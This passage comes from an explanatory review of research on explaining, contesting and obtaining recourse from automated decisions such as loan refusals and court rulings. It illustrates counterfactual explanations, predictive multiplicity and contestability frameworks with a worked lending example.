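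The study gives some reason to suspect that the effect would be the same for sound and unsound rulings. Explaining how the AI worked in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining how it had reached its recommendation, though a general explanation could hardly reveal a mistake in one case. The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, describes explanations as a signal that the court takes people's concerns seriously. People are right to value that respect, but a court can treat them respectfully and still get the facts wrong, so feeling respected does not help them judge whether they have grounds for appeal. Górski's comparison with judges also depends on people appealing, because a higher court can test a judge's written reasons only if someone asks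 it to.

To settle this, researchers would need to explain both sound and faulty rulings to people and see which ones they challenge. There is little evidence so far. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Arguments on both sides

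If giving reasons for one answer mainly persuades people to accept it, a system could instead present the case for several answers and let the user decide. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed decision aids that help people weigh competing hypotheses without recommending one. The exam experiment took a similar approach by presenting arguments for and against.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, designed an aid that gives a doctor two possible diagnoses with an argument for each. The doctor then chooses between them, much as a judge hears two parties. In one variant a single system presents both diagnoses, and in the other two systems each argue for one. They plan to compare both variants with an ordinary aid that recommends one diagnosis, using cases from a medical journal. They were still collecting data when they published the design.

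A drawback of this approach is that when only one of the two diagnoses is correct, the doctor also reads a persuasive argument for a wrong one. Fregosi expects doctors to make more correct diagnoses with the ordinary aid, which is right 80 percent of the time in the experiment, but to feel more responsible for the decision when they see two competing diagnoses. A questionnaire of 22 statements, such as "I felt fully in control of the decision-making process", will measure that feeling, but not how much control the doctors actually had. If doctors feel more responsible but misdiagnose more patients, patients would seem to have little reason to welcome the change.

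Simply showing people that an AI's assessments disagree may also have little effect. The AI in the used-car experiment assessed each car once from photographs and once from technical specifications, then combined the two assessments. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants both. When the assessments agreed, people followed the combined advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement had no bearing on whether the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, people behaved as if they had not seen the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing these only when they conflict, telling users what a conflict implies about reliability, and explaining the conflict.

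### JudgmentLens

Checking an AI's output takes time, and people may skip it even when they could do it well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *JudgmentLens* that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if challenging what an AI has written takes too much effort. Their system is meant to reduce that effort for people without legal training who have to read a court judgment.

The research began with a survey of 34 people in China who had been through legal proceedings. Half rated the court's judgment in their case as hard to understand, and 24 had trouble with the parts stating which evidence the court had admitted. One man who had lost a debt case asked a chatbot for help and received definitions of legal terms, but he wanted to know why the judge had found his screenshots of bank transfers insufficient.

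JudgmentLens uses a language model to turn a court judgment into a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of the evidence. For each piece of evidence, the table gives what a party wanted to prove with it, whether the court accepted it and why, and how it affected the ruling. Clicking an icon beside an item opens the original judgment at the relevant paragraph. Another page lists deadlines, including the one for an appeal.

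Chen and colleagues tested JudgmentLens by having 16 people without legal training read two theft judgments of about 14 pages each, one in the system and one as an ordinary PDF. Reading took 10.4 minutes on average with JudgmentLens and 14.7 with the PDF. Participants also reported less effort with JudgmentLens and rated their understanding at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the PDF. Their comprehension test scores were only slightly higher, at 8.8 out of 10 compared with 7.8, and the difference may be due to chance. As with the visual puzzles, perceived understanding improved more clearly than measured performance.

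Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish whether JudgmentLens helps people catch mistakes. They checked the generated material against the judgments beforehand, planted no errors in it, and did not measure whether readers would have found any. The sample was small, the sessions were short and the readers were not parties to the cases. A link to a source also does not guarantee that the AI has interpreted the source correctly. One participant complained that a link sometimes opened several passages, and that they had to reread them all to find the right one.

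Afterwards, the same 16 people read a third judgment with the DeepSeek chatbot beside the PDF. This condition always came last and used a different case, so the two tools cannot be compared fairly. But one participant described a problem with relying on a chatbot for explanations, telling Chen and colleagues that it was hard to come up with questions without knowing which parts of the case mattered. Of the three ways of reading, 13 of the 16 participants ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently. Yet participants gave the plain PDF the highest average rating for how well they could verify what they read, and five would still trust it most for a decision with serious consequences.

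## Recourse: being told what to change

Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the present decision is correct. A refused loan applicant may want this advice if they accept the lender's reasons but still need the loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this applicant as someone who believes they would not have repaid and wants to change both that fact and the decision. An applicant who thinks the lender was wrong instead needs evidence for overturning the decision.

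### Finding the nearest approval

Most recourse methods build on the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It states that a person got a certain score because some of their features had certain values, and that with other values for those features, and everything else unchanged, the score would have been different. Ideally it changes the values as little as possible. To find such an explanation, software keeps the model fixed and searches for the altered file x′ that solves

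arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between x and the altered file x′. The squared term penalises missing the target score. The software solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′.

The small lender's applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and a score of 36, and needs a score of 40. Raising the income by 2 gives 2 × 32 − 3 × 8 = 40. Lowering the debt by about 1.33 gives 2 × 30 − 3 × 6.67 ≈ 40. Many combinations of the two changes also work, such as raising the income by 1 and lowering the debt by about 0.67.

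The distance d determines which of these the applicant hears about. If it simply adds up thousands of euros, paying off 1.33 of debt is a smaller change than earning 2 more. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose this deviation is 10 for income and 4 for debt. The change in income then counts as 2/10 = 0.2 and the change in debt as 1.33/4 = 0.33, so the software recommends earning more. With ordinary straight-line distance, it would recommend raising income by 0.62 and reducing debt by 0.92. All three recommendations are correct for the same model, but the applicant would probably see only one.

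Wachter and colleagues found the same effect with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT entrance test. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Using squared straight-line distance, the software found that raising the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, would give the student an average prediction. Using the weighted distance, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

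For two black students, the nearest counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues found included a change of race. The network would have given one of them an average prediction with an LSAT score of 33.5, but only if the student had also been white. These counterfactuals are good evidence that the network used race, but the students can't act on them because they can't change their race.

### Turning a counterfactual into advice

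In 2019, Ustun, Spangher and Liu defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision through "actionable" features, meaning ones the person can act on. Designers can rule out changes to race, for example, and let age only go up. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object to leaving these choices to programmers and would have panels of experts and affected people decide what counts as actionable. Ustun and colleagues counted debt as actionable, but some Americans with large student loans may never manage to pay them down, and bankruptcy rarely cancels them. Features that a person could change separately may also be impossible to change together. Someone could study for a master's degree or work overtime to clear a debt, but would struggle to do both at once.

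The software must also account for how hard each change is. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a student with a grade average of 3.0 and a score of 1200 on the SAT, a college entrance test. The university would admit this student with either an average of 3.6 or an SAT score of 1500. If raising the average by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining 10 SAT points, raising it to 3.6 takes as much effort as gaining 60. The other option requires gaining 300, so the student should work on the grades. The published calculation mistakenly has 600 instead of 60, so the resulting advice is to retake the test. The student could hardly detect this error from the recommendation alone.

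Even a good estimate of how much effort a change takes will be wrong for some people, because some students find tests easy and others find coursework easy. One solution is to offer several options. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, want these to differ in how long they take and what resources they require. They cite a survey in which only 16 of 60 recourse methods aimed for variety. They also warn that a long list can leave people less able to choose, and say that only studies with users can establish how many options are best.

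Changing one feature often changes others. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 2,000 euros more but has to borrow 1,000 euros for a car to get there. The extra income adds 4 points and the loan takes away 3, so the applicant scores 37 and is refused again. Side effects can also help. If the applicant puts a quarter of any extra income towards the debt, each extra 1,000 euros adds 2.75 points instead of 2, and a raise of about 1,450 euros is enough.

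Causal recourse takes this into account by searching for an action instead of an altered file. It chooses the action a that

minimises c(x, a) subject to P(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

where c is the cost of the action, do(a) means that the person carries it out with all its side effects, and t is the chance of approval that the advice should reach. The calculation requires a causal model, which describes how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without one, because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also wanted people to be able to check their files for errors, and a clerk who mistypes a debt does not thereby change the recorded income. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien add that a causal model may miss some obstacles. A woman may not see more education as open to her if her community would frown on it, though it is causally possible.

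### How long the advice stays good

The applicant needs months to earn more or pay off a debt, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the new version subtracts 3.2 points per thousand euros of debt instead of 3. An applicant who has raised their income to 32 as advised now scores 64 − 25.6 = 38.4, and the lender refuses again.

Advice can fail under a new model even if that model is no better than the old one, because equally good models can give the same person different decisions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method for finding advice that holds for every model in an approximated set of equally accurate ones. Such advice can require a bigger change. To be approved under both versions of the lender's formula by earning more, the applicant would need an extra 2,800 euros instead of 2,000. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lp-Bounded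 Model Change* (2025) notes that guarding against hostile model changes can make advice much harder to follow, and computes the easiest advice for a more restricted kind of model change. According to *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024), advice can also stop working as circumstances change, whether or not it rests on a causal model.

Following the advice may also fail because other applicants improve too. If a lender can fund only 40 loans per 100 applicants, it will approve the 40 applicants with the highest scores, and the threshold will rise when refused applicants improve theirs. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated such competition and measured how often people who followed the advice got what they wanted. In nine versions of the simulation, the advice was rarely reliable over 50 rounds. They warn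 that such advice can amount to a false promise.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) tested recourse on four real datasets, two of them about credit, and two artificial ones. When every refused applicant who could reach the old threshold did so, the share of refused applicants who were then accepted hardly rose. Aiming above the old threshold worked better but took more effort. On Californian income data, with the highest limit on effort, individual targets got 51.4 percent of refused applicants accepted, with an average effort of 1.11 on the paper's scale. A single higher target for everyone achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of 0.61.

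Telling applicants what to change does not increase the number of loans. If there are 40 loans for 100 applicants, at least 20 of the 60 refused will miss out again whatever they do, and any others who succeed will displace someone who would have been approved. Jabbari's method, which did not have equality among its goals, also selects whom to advise. On another income dataset, it advised 84 percent of the eligible men but only 67 percent of the eligible women.

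### Changing the score without changing the person

Some advice stops working once many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company whose model screens applicants for programming jobs. The model uses a master's degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, as signs of skill. An applicant told to be more active there can install a tool that posts small changes every day. If many applicants do this, activity no longer indicates skill, the retrained model no longer relies on it, and those who followed the advice are refused again.

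The degree helps make someone a good programmer, whereas the GitHub activity is a result of being one. König and colleagues therefore favour improvement-focused recourse, which changes one term in the formula for causal recourse:

minimise c(x, a) subject to P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

For a lender, "qualified" means that the applicant would repay, so this method would not recommend moving a debt into a spouse's name.

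In one test, König and colleagues used real data on students' first-year college grades and retrained the model on a mixture in which a third of the data came from people who had followed advice. The acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80 percent with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, but did not fall with improvement-focused recourse. The gap was this large partly because König and colleagues made it easier to change the result of being qualified than the cause. Like Jabbari, they calculated how applicants would respond and did not observe real ones.

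Even advice to make a real improvement can fail. König and colleagues constructed an example in which the company rejects only people with no degree and no GitHub activity. These people all lack a certain independence that makes a good programmer. When they get degrees and reapply, a degree becomes a weaker sign of skill. If they make up only 20 percent of the new training data, the updated model rejects everyone with a degree, including people it would have accepted before.

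Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a legal remedy instead of a statistical one, in which advice either stays valid indefinitely or carries an expiry date, and anyone who meets its conditions in time gets the loan even if the rule has since become stricter. The cost to the lender depends on the advice. An applicant who has become more likely to repay is a reasonable risk under any version of the model, but one who has only moved a debt on paper is not. A lender bound by its advice would therefore have a reason to recommend real improvements. If it can make only a fixed number of loans, it would also have to limit how many people it advises.

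### Real options

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's moral case for recourse is that people cannot plan their lives without a way to get bad decisions reversed. The case is strongest for people with little to fall back on. In a survey they cite, only 41 percent of American adults could have paid an unexpected 500-dollar bill from their existing finances. They also point out that the well-off already have recourse, since they can hire a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled or call in a favour to get a job. On this view, the task is to distribute recourse more fairly.

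Sullivan and Verreault-Julien base their argument on the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen, which assesses how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be, not only by their resources or formal rights. A lender may tell two applicants that they each need to earn 2,000 euros more. One can take extra shifts, while the other looks after a sick parent in the evenings. The lender's software treats the change as equally difficult for both, but only the first applicant has a real option.

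They conclude that recourse should be treated as a recommendation and judged by whether people can carry it out, not by how well it explains the model. They acknowledge that usable advice can conceal discrimination. If a recourse tool treated race as fixed, the black law student would be advised only to get a higher LSAT score, and would not learn that a white student could manage with a lower one.

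Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also disagree with Venkatasubramanian and Alfano about very demanding advice. Telling a would-be pilot with poor eyesight to have risky surgery may suggest that those who decline have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would therefore set a limit on the burden, above which the system still shows the route but warns that it is probably too onerous. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reply that designers seldom know enough about people to judge what is too onerous for them, and that discouraging someone can take away an option. Stating the likely time and expense plainly would address most of both concerns.

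### Adapting to the rule

A deeper objection is that recourse leaves people to adapt to a rule they may have good reason to reject. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that recourse "usually begins once the target has already been fixed". The applicant can choose between earning more and owing less, but has no say in whether income and debt are the right criteria. Huang and Grote add that organisations can use recourse to steer people's financial and educational choices, which some critics consider paternalistic. They also say that recourse places the burden of change on the person even when the decision was morally wrong.

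The force of this point depends on the rule. Pilots need good eyesight, so few people would object to a rule that requires it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a hiring tool that favoured applicants named Jared. Advising people to change their name would help those who did so. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think such manipulation can be justified when a system is blatantly unfair, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien see no objection to it from the applicant's point of view. Both positions are reasonable for someone who needs a job now, but other applicants would still face the same tool.

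Improvement-focused recourse partly answers the objection, because it would not recommend that applicants change their name, which would not make them better at the job. But the organisation still decides what counts as improvement. For example, a lender wants repayment, and an applicant might become more likely to repay by giving up a degree course for full-time work, against their own longer-term plans.

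A related worry is that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes people need it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that society can work on both. The same reply applies here, since an applicant can pay off a debt while campaigning against the way lenders count it. But doing both takes time and money, and people who are often refused tend to have little of either.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend sending refused applicants a letter that lists the changes that would lead to approval. The letter tells them to appeal if they believe their file should already show those changes, and otherwise to make the changes by a certain date. Neither option fits well for an applicant who owes their parents 8,000 euros and pays no instalments, because the debt is recorded correctly but the applicant thinks it should not count.

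## Contestability: what it takes to show that a decision is wrong

The applicant who owes 8,000 euros to their parents wants approval for the loan they have already requested, not advice on paying off the debt. Recourse cannot get them that approval. To contest the refusal, they have to say what is wrong with it and give the lender a reason to change it.

Researchers disagree about what a contestable system should let people challenge, and about when a challenge should succeed.

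### Three definitions

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, give the broadest definition. For them, a contestable system is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, during its design as well as after a decision. They reviewed the research published between 2016 and 2021 and drew out five features of such a system. For the small lender, these might look as follows:

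1. **Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour.** An outside organisation's system also scores each application, and a person looks at the case if the two results conflict.
2. **Interactive control over automated decisions.** A loan officer can override the score or add information that the file lacks.
3. **Explanations of system behaviour.** The lender tells applicants how it reached the decision and why it considers the decision a good one.
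4. **Human review and intervention requests.** Applicants can put their case to someone who has the authority to change the decision.
5. **Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties.** The lender documents how it built the model and how well it performs, so that outsiders can examine the whole system.

The framework also contains six practices for the organisations that build and run such systems. These organisations should assess possible harms before they start, let affected people argue about the choice of data and design (which Alfrink and colleagues call an "agonistic" approach), and test the system during development. After release, they should monitor its performance. Throughout, they should teach people how the system works and where it fails, and accept oversight by outside bodies.

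Huang and Grote define contestability much more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Revoking includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. They treat whether the lender should use the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Developers and decision makers have to justify a model, but the person who contests a decision has to find the error in it.

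Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard, and so justifies a review, if it shows a serious possibility of error. It meets the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. Their definition requires only the triggering standard. An applicant with a receipt for a 2,000-euro repayment should get a review, even if the clerk then finds that the receipt belongs to a different debt.

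Freiesleben and colleagues set out formally when a decision is wrong. They compare the lender's actual decision with two kinds of correct decision, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

normatively correct decision: d* = y

epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The applicant's true features are x, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays. The lender has only the features on file, x̃, and the model's estimate of the probability, p̂. To be approved, an applicant needs a probability of repayment above the threshold τ. A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid (y = 1). It is epistemically contestable if the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's true features is above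 the threshold (p(x) > τ).

Suppose the small lender wants to lend only to people whose probability of repaying is above 90 percent, and uses a score of 40 as the cutoff. If 93 out of 100 people with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 would repay, the formula scores them too low and refusing them is epistemically incorrect. If only 85 would repay, refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, but 85 of the refusals are normatively incorrect. Even a lender that applies its own standard perfectly can therefore refuse many people who would have repaid, and nobody can tell at the time who they are.

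### Contestation and recourse

Recourse concerns the next decision, while contestation concerns one already made, so they require different information. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know about features they can change, such as debt, but the grounds for contesting a decision often involve features people cannot change, such as race. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

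They also describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial, because an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face legal claims. Freiesleben and colleagues instead analyse a case where both sides want the same thing, because the lender wants to lend to people who will repay and an applicant who will repay wants to prove it. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and leave open who should provide the evidence and mediate in those disputes.

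The same lender could accept some complaints and resist others. It gains a good customer by correcting a mistyped debt, so it has little reason to resist. A complaint that casts doubt on the whole model is more threatening because it could reopen thousands of other refusals.

### Why explanations show only an error nearby

In 2018, Selbst and Barocas proposed that people could find grounds for contesting a decision by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree trained on German credit records with no limit on its size. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one case, also indicated that asking for more money helped.

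This makes the model look foolish, but it does not establish that the applicant should have got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never took in |
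| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features clear the lender's own threshold | Wrong entries in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors that conflict with sound intuitions |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | LIME weights that conflict with sound intuitions |

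Their argument about counterfactuals relies on the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision:

1. The model refused the applicant.
2. The counterfactual describes a very similar person whom the model would approve.
3. If the intuition is sound here, both people should get the same decision.
4. One of the two decisions is therefore wrong, so there is an error somewhere near the applicant.

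When a refused person compares their case with an approved one, the error may be the other person's approval. To show this, Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a model with a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the person's true probability of a good outcome. The correct rule is to approve people above 0.5. The model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. (The published example uses 0.25, but this gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, which would also lead to a refusal.) Both people should be refused, so the person at 0.2 has found a real error that does not help their case.

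The intuition also fails near any threshold. The small lender refuses someone with 39.9 points and approves someone with 40, although they are almost equally likely to repay. Neither decision is necessarily a mistake, because the lender has to draw the line somewhere.

LIME provides even weaker grounds. In the same imaginary model, the estimates fall as x rises from 0.5 to 1, although the true probability rises. LIME would show that the direction is wrong, but the model correctly approves someone at 0.6 and everyone close to them.

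Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, looks for a short list of conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in cases near the applicant's. For the small lender, one anchor is "income below 32 and debt of at least 8", because nobody who meets both conditions can reach 40 points. An applicant might object that some people who meet both conditions clearly deserve a loan. If so, the model is wrong about those people, but it may not be wrong about the applicant.

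However, the argument about Anchors has a gap. If people with certain features deserve a loan under a sound rule, and the applicant has those features, then the refusal is wrong in the applicant's own case. The rule and the refusal are enough to prove this without the anchor. The hard part is finding a rule that the lender accepts as sound.

### Wrong entries in the file

An incorrect record gives the applicant much stronger grounds for contesting the refusal. If the true debt is 6 instead of 8, the score is 42 and no longer justifies a refusal, so the applicant doesn't have to criticise the formula. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is correct, which the lender can hardly deny while using the model.

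The correction must also be large enough to change the decision. With a true debt of 7, the score would be 39 and the lender would still refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data used about them and to have "what-if" access, which lets them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the result. Without seeing the data, people often cannot spot errors, for example when a bank has collected records that belong to someone else with the same name.

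Counterfactual explanations do not reliably reveal wrong entries. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The recorded ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a typing error, outdated data or a mistake in the formula. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that her actual ratio already is, but if it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have led to approval, she learns nothing about the error. It would be simpler for the bank to show Aisha her file, ask whether it is right, and run the application again if it isn't.

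### When equally good models disagree

Even if the applicant's file is correct, weights other than 2 and 3 might have fitted the lender's past data equally well. For example, a formula that subtracts 2.5 points per thousand euros of debt would give the applicant 2 × 30 − 2.5 × 8 = 40 points, enough for the loan to be approved. Such predictive multiplicity arises because analysts have to make some arbitrary choices, such as which random numbers to start the fitting procedure with.

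Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this disagreement puts a lower limit on how often the modelling process gets a particular person's decision wrong:

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has an estimated probability of at least 0.30 of deciding this case wrongly.

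The 30 percent probability describes the lender's choice of model before it is made, not the chance that the applicant was wrongly refused. Once the lender has used one of the 70 models that refuse, the refusal is either right or wrong, and the vote alone is not enough to determine which. The figure would still be 0.30 if the lender had used one of the 30 models that approve. It also doesn't measure how likely the applicant is to repay. If all 100 models refused, the limit would be zero, but they could still all be wrong because they were trained on the same data.

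A 30 to 70 split among the models shows that the applicant's result depended partly on arbitrary choices. The lender owes the applicant a reason for preferring its model to the 30 that would have approved the loan. Without one, it can hardly treat the refusal as settled. In Huang and Grote's terms, this seems enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision. A lender that approved everyone with 30 favourable models would in effect lower its approval threshold.

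The reason for the disagreement matters too. All 100 estimates may lie close to the threshold, which makes the applicant a borderline case. They may also range from very low to very high, which suggests that the models have learned little about people like this applicant, and a person who looks at the file is then more likely to add something useful. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell each person how much the models disagree, using randomly chosen models so that nobody can pick the ones that agree. This would be expensive, because each model would also have to meet the organisation's standards of fairness and accountability.

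### Evidence the model never took in

The applicant who owes money to their parents may have a correct file, and the models may all agree. The applicant objects that the model's inputs include the size of the debt but not the fact that the applicant pays no instalments. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if taking it into account would reverse the decision. The refusal may be epistemically correct given only income and debt, but incorrect once the lender also considers the repayment terms.

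Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right for 95 percent of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5 percent. To argue this, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and many patients would not know that.

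The philosophical basis for admitting such evidence is the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that the best possible model with extra features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best one without them. Their proof holds when the threshold is 50 percent, but the claim can fail at other thresholds.

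Suppose the lender requires a repayment probability above 90 percent and has 100 applicants, each with a 93 percent probability based on their file. It approves them all, and 7 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a probability of 98 percent and 50 with 88 percent. The lender approves the first 50, of whom 1 defaults, and refuses the others, of whom 44 would have repaid. The number of wrong decisions rises from 7 to 45. But a 90 percent threshold implies that a default costs the lender nine times as much as losing a good customer, so its losses fall from the equivalent of 63 lost good customers to 53. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, but it can also lead the lender to wrongly refuse more people.

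The case for hearing an individual applicant still holds, since applicants would submit only evidence that helps them, but the lender then has a reason to ask what they have left out. The lender also has no model for how much an informal family loan should count, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it makes enough of a difference. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and argue that the GDPR's right to express a point of view can cover submitting such evidence.

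Some wrong decisions will survive any review. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant for whom all the evidence points to default but who will later win the lottery and repay. The refusal is normatively incorrect, but nobody could have shown that when the lender made the decision.

### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote think that the right counterfactual is sometimes enough to contest a decision. If an employer's model would have offered Kenji an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he can demand that the employer revoke the rejection. This is compatible with the argument that counterfactuals reveal only an error nearby, because that argument is about whether a decision is accurate by the organisation's own standard. Kenji's complaint is that the model used a feature the employer had no right to use.

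The employer might never give him that counterfactual. It could instead say that one more year of experience would have got him the interview, which may also be true. Supplying every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because features may need to be changed together. For example, a model might reject a black woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. Five forbidden features already give 31 combinations to change.

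Other complaints need more than a counterfactual. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm after personality tests. To contest a rejection, he would have had to show that his test score caused it, that his bipolar disorder had lowered the score, and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

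Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had scored better on the test, and then if he had been of a different race. The employer could no longer choose only the explanations that suited it, and Behm could use what he knew about himself to decide what to ask.

The limit exists because the answers can reveal the model or other people's private data. If the small lender's applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum, two questions are enough to work out both weights. An income of 31 would give 38 points, and a debt of 7 would give 39. A larger model would take many more questions, but the risk is similar. A stricter limit protects the model better but makes people less likely to find the evidence they need.

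People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows everything about their life except which part of it is causing the pain. A doctor can help by asking the right questions, and Huang and Grote suggest that advisers like those Vredenburgh proposes could do the same. They acknowledge that relying on advisers removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as explanations that take few resources to provide, and leave open how much of a burden is tolerable.

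### Systems that take part in the argument

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that software could handle some of the exchange between the applicant and the lender. Computational argumentation represents information as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and uses fixed rules to determine which arguments to accept. Under one common rule, an argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it has been defeated.

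For the small lender, the network might begin with "a debt of 8,000 euros makes repayment less likely". The applicant attacks this with "I pay no instalments on it". The lender replies, "Your parents could ask for the money at any time", and the applicant produces a signed agreement that they will not do so for ten years. Nothing attacks the agreement, so it defeats the lender's reply. This reinstates the applicant's point about instalments, which defeats the original argument.

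Leofante and colleagues distinguish between contesting a particular output, the reasoning that led to it, and the model as a whole. In their example, a lender approves only applicants in continuous employment, which requires having a job and having taken no career breaks. An applicant refused because of a break could contest the refusal by showing that an employer had encouraged the break for training. They could contest the reasoning by objecting that parental leave should not count as a break. Or they could contest the model by denying that a loan should depend on continuous employment. If an objection succeeds, the system has to be able to change, for example by adding an exception for parental leave.

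Adding an exception to three written rules is easy, but adding one to a large neural network may require retraining. The proposal is a position paper, and Leofante and colleagues write that building a complete system still requires considerable engineering work. Some legal scholars are also sceptical of the aim. Alfrink and colleagues cite Sarra's argument that a person and a machine cannot have a meaningful exchange of this kind, because computation can explain how a decision came about but not why it is right. Argumentation software can include reasons why a decision is right, but only if people enter them and decide which are relevant. In the loan example, someone still has to judge whether the parents' agreement is genuine.

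### Scoring contestability

To measure how contestable a system is, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose the Contestability Assessment Scale. It rates eight properties and combines them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = Σ weight × (points awarded / maximum points)

Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and built-in safeguards each have 0.12, while adaptivity and auditing each have 0.10. Ease of contestation and the quality of explanations each have 0.07.

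In one of their examples, a hospital uses a system to help radiologists read chest X-rays. Patients have no formal way to appeal, and nobody tells them they have a right to contest decisions. The system still scores 0.551, partly because it produces heat maps and keeps logs. In another example, the published total for a bank's loan system is 0.44, but the scores listed for the eight properties add up to 0.513.

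The larger problem is that high scores on some properties can make up for a zero on others. A system that nobody could contest would score zero for openness and ease of contestation, but could still score up to 0.81 from the other six properties. The prisoner with a full explanation of his sentence and no appeal would be in such a system. The questionnaire behind the scale is more useful than the total, because it covers practical matters such as deadlines, fees, languages and protection against retaliation. An organisation could treat some of these as minimum requirements instead of averaging them with the rest.

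### How experts connect explanation and contestation

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped prepare the EU's AI Act. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, such as "Requesting new decisions". They often put the explanation cards into one group but spread the contestation cards over several groups, with names such as "control", "appeals procedure" and "auditing".

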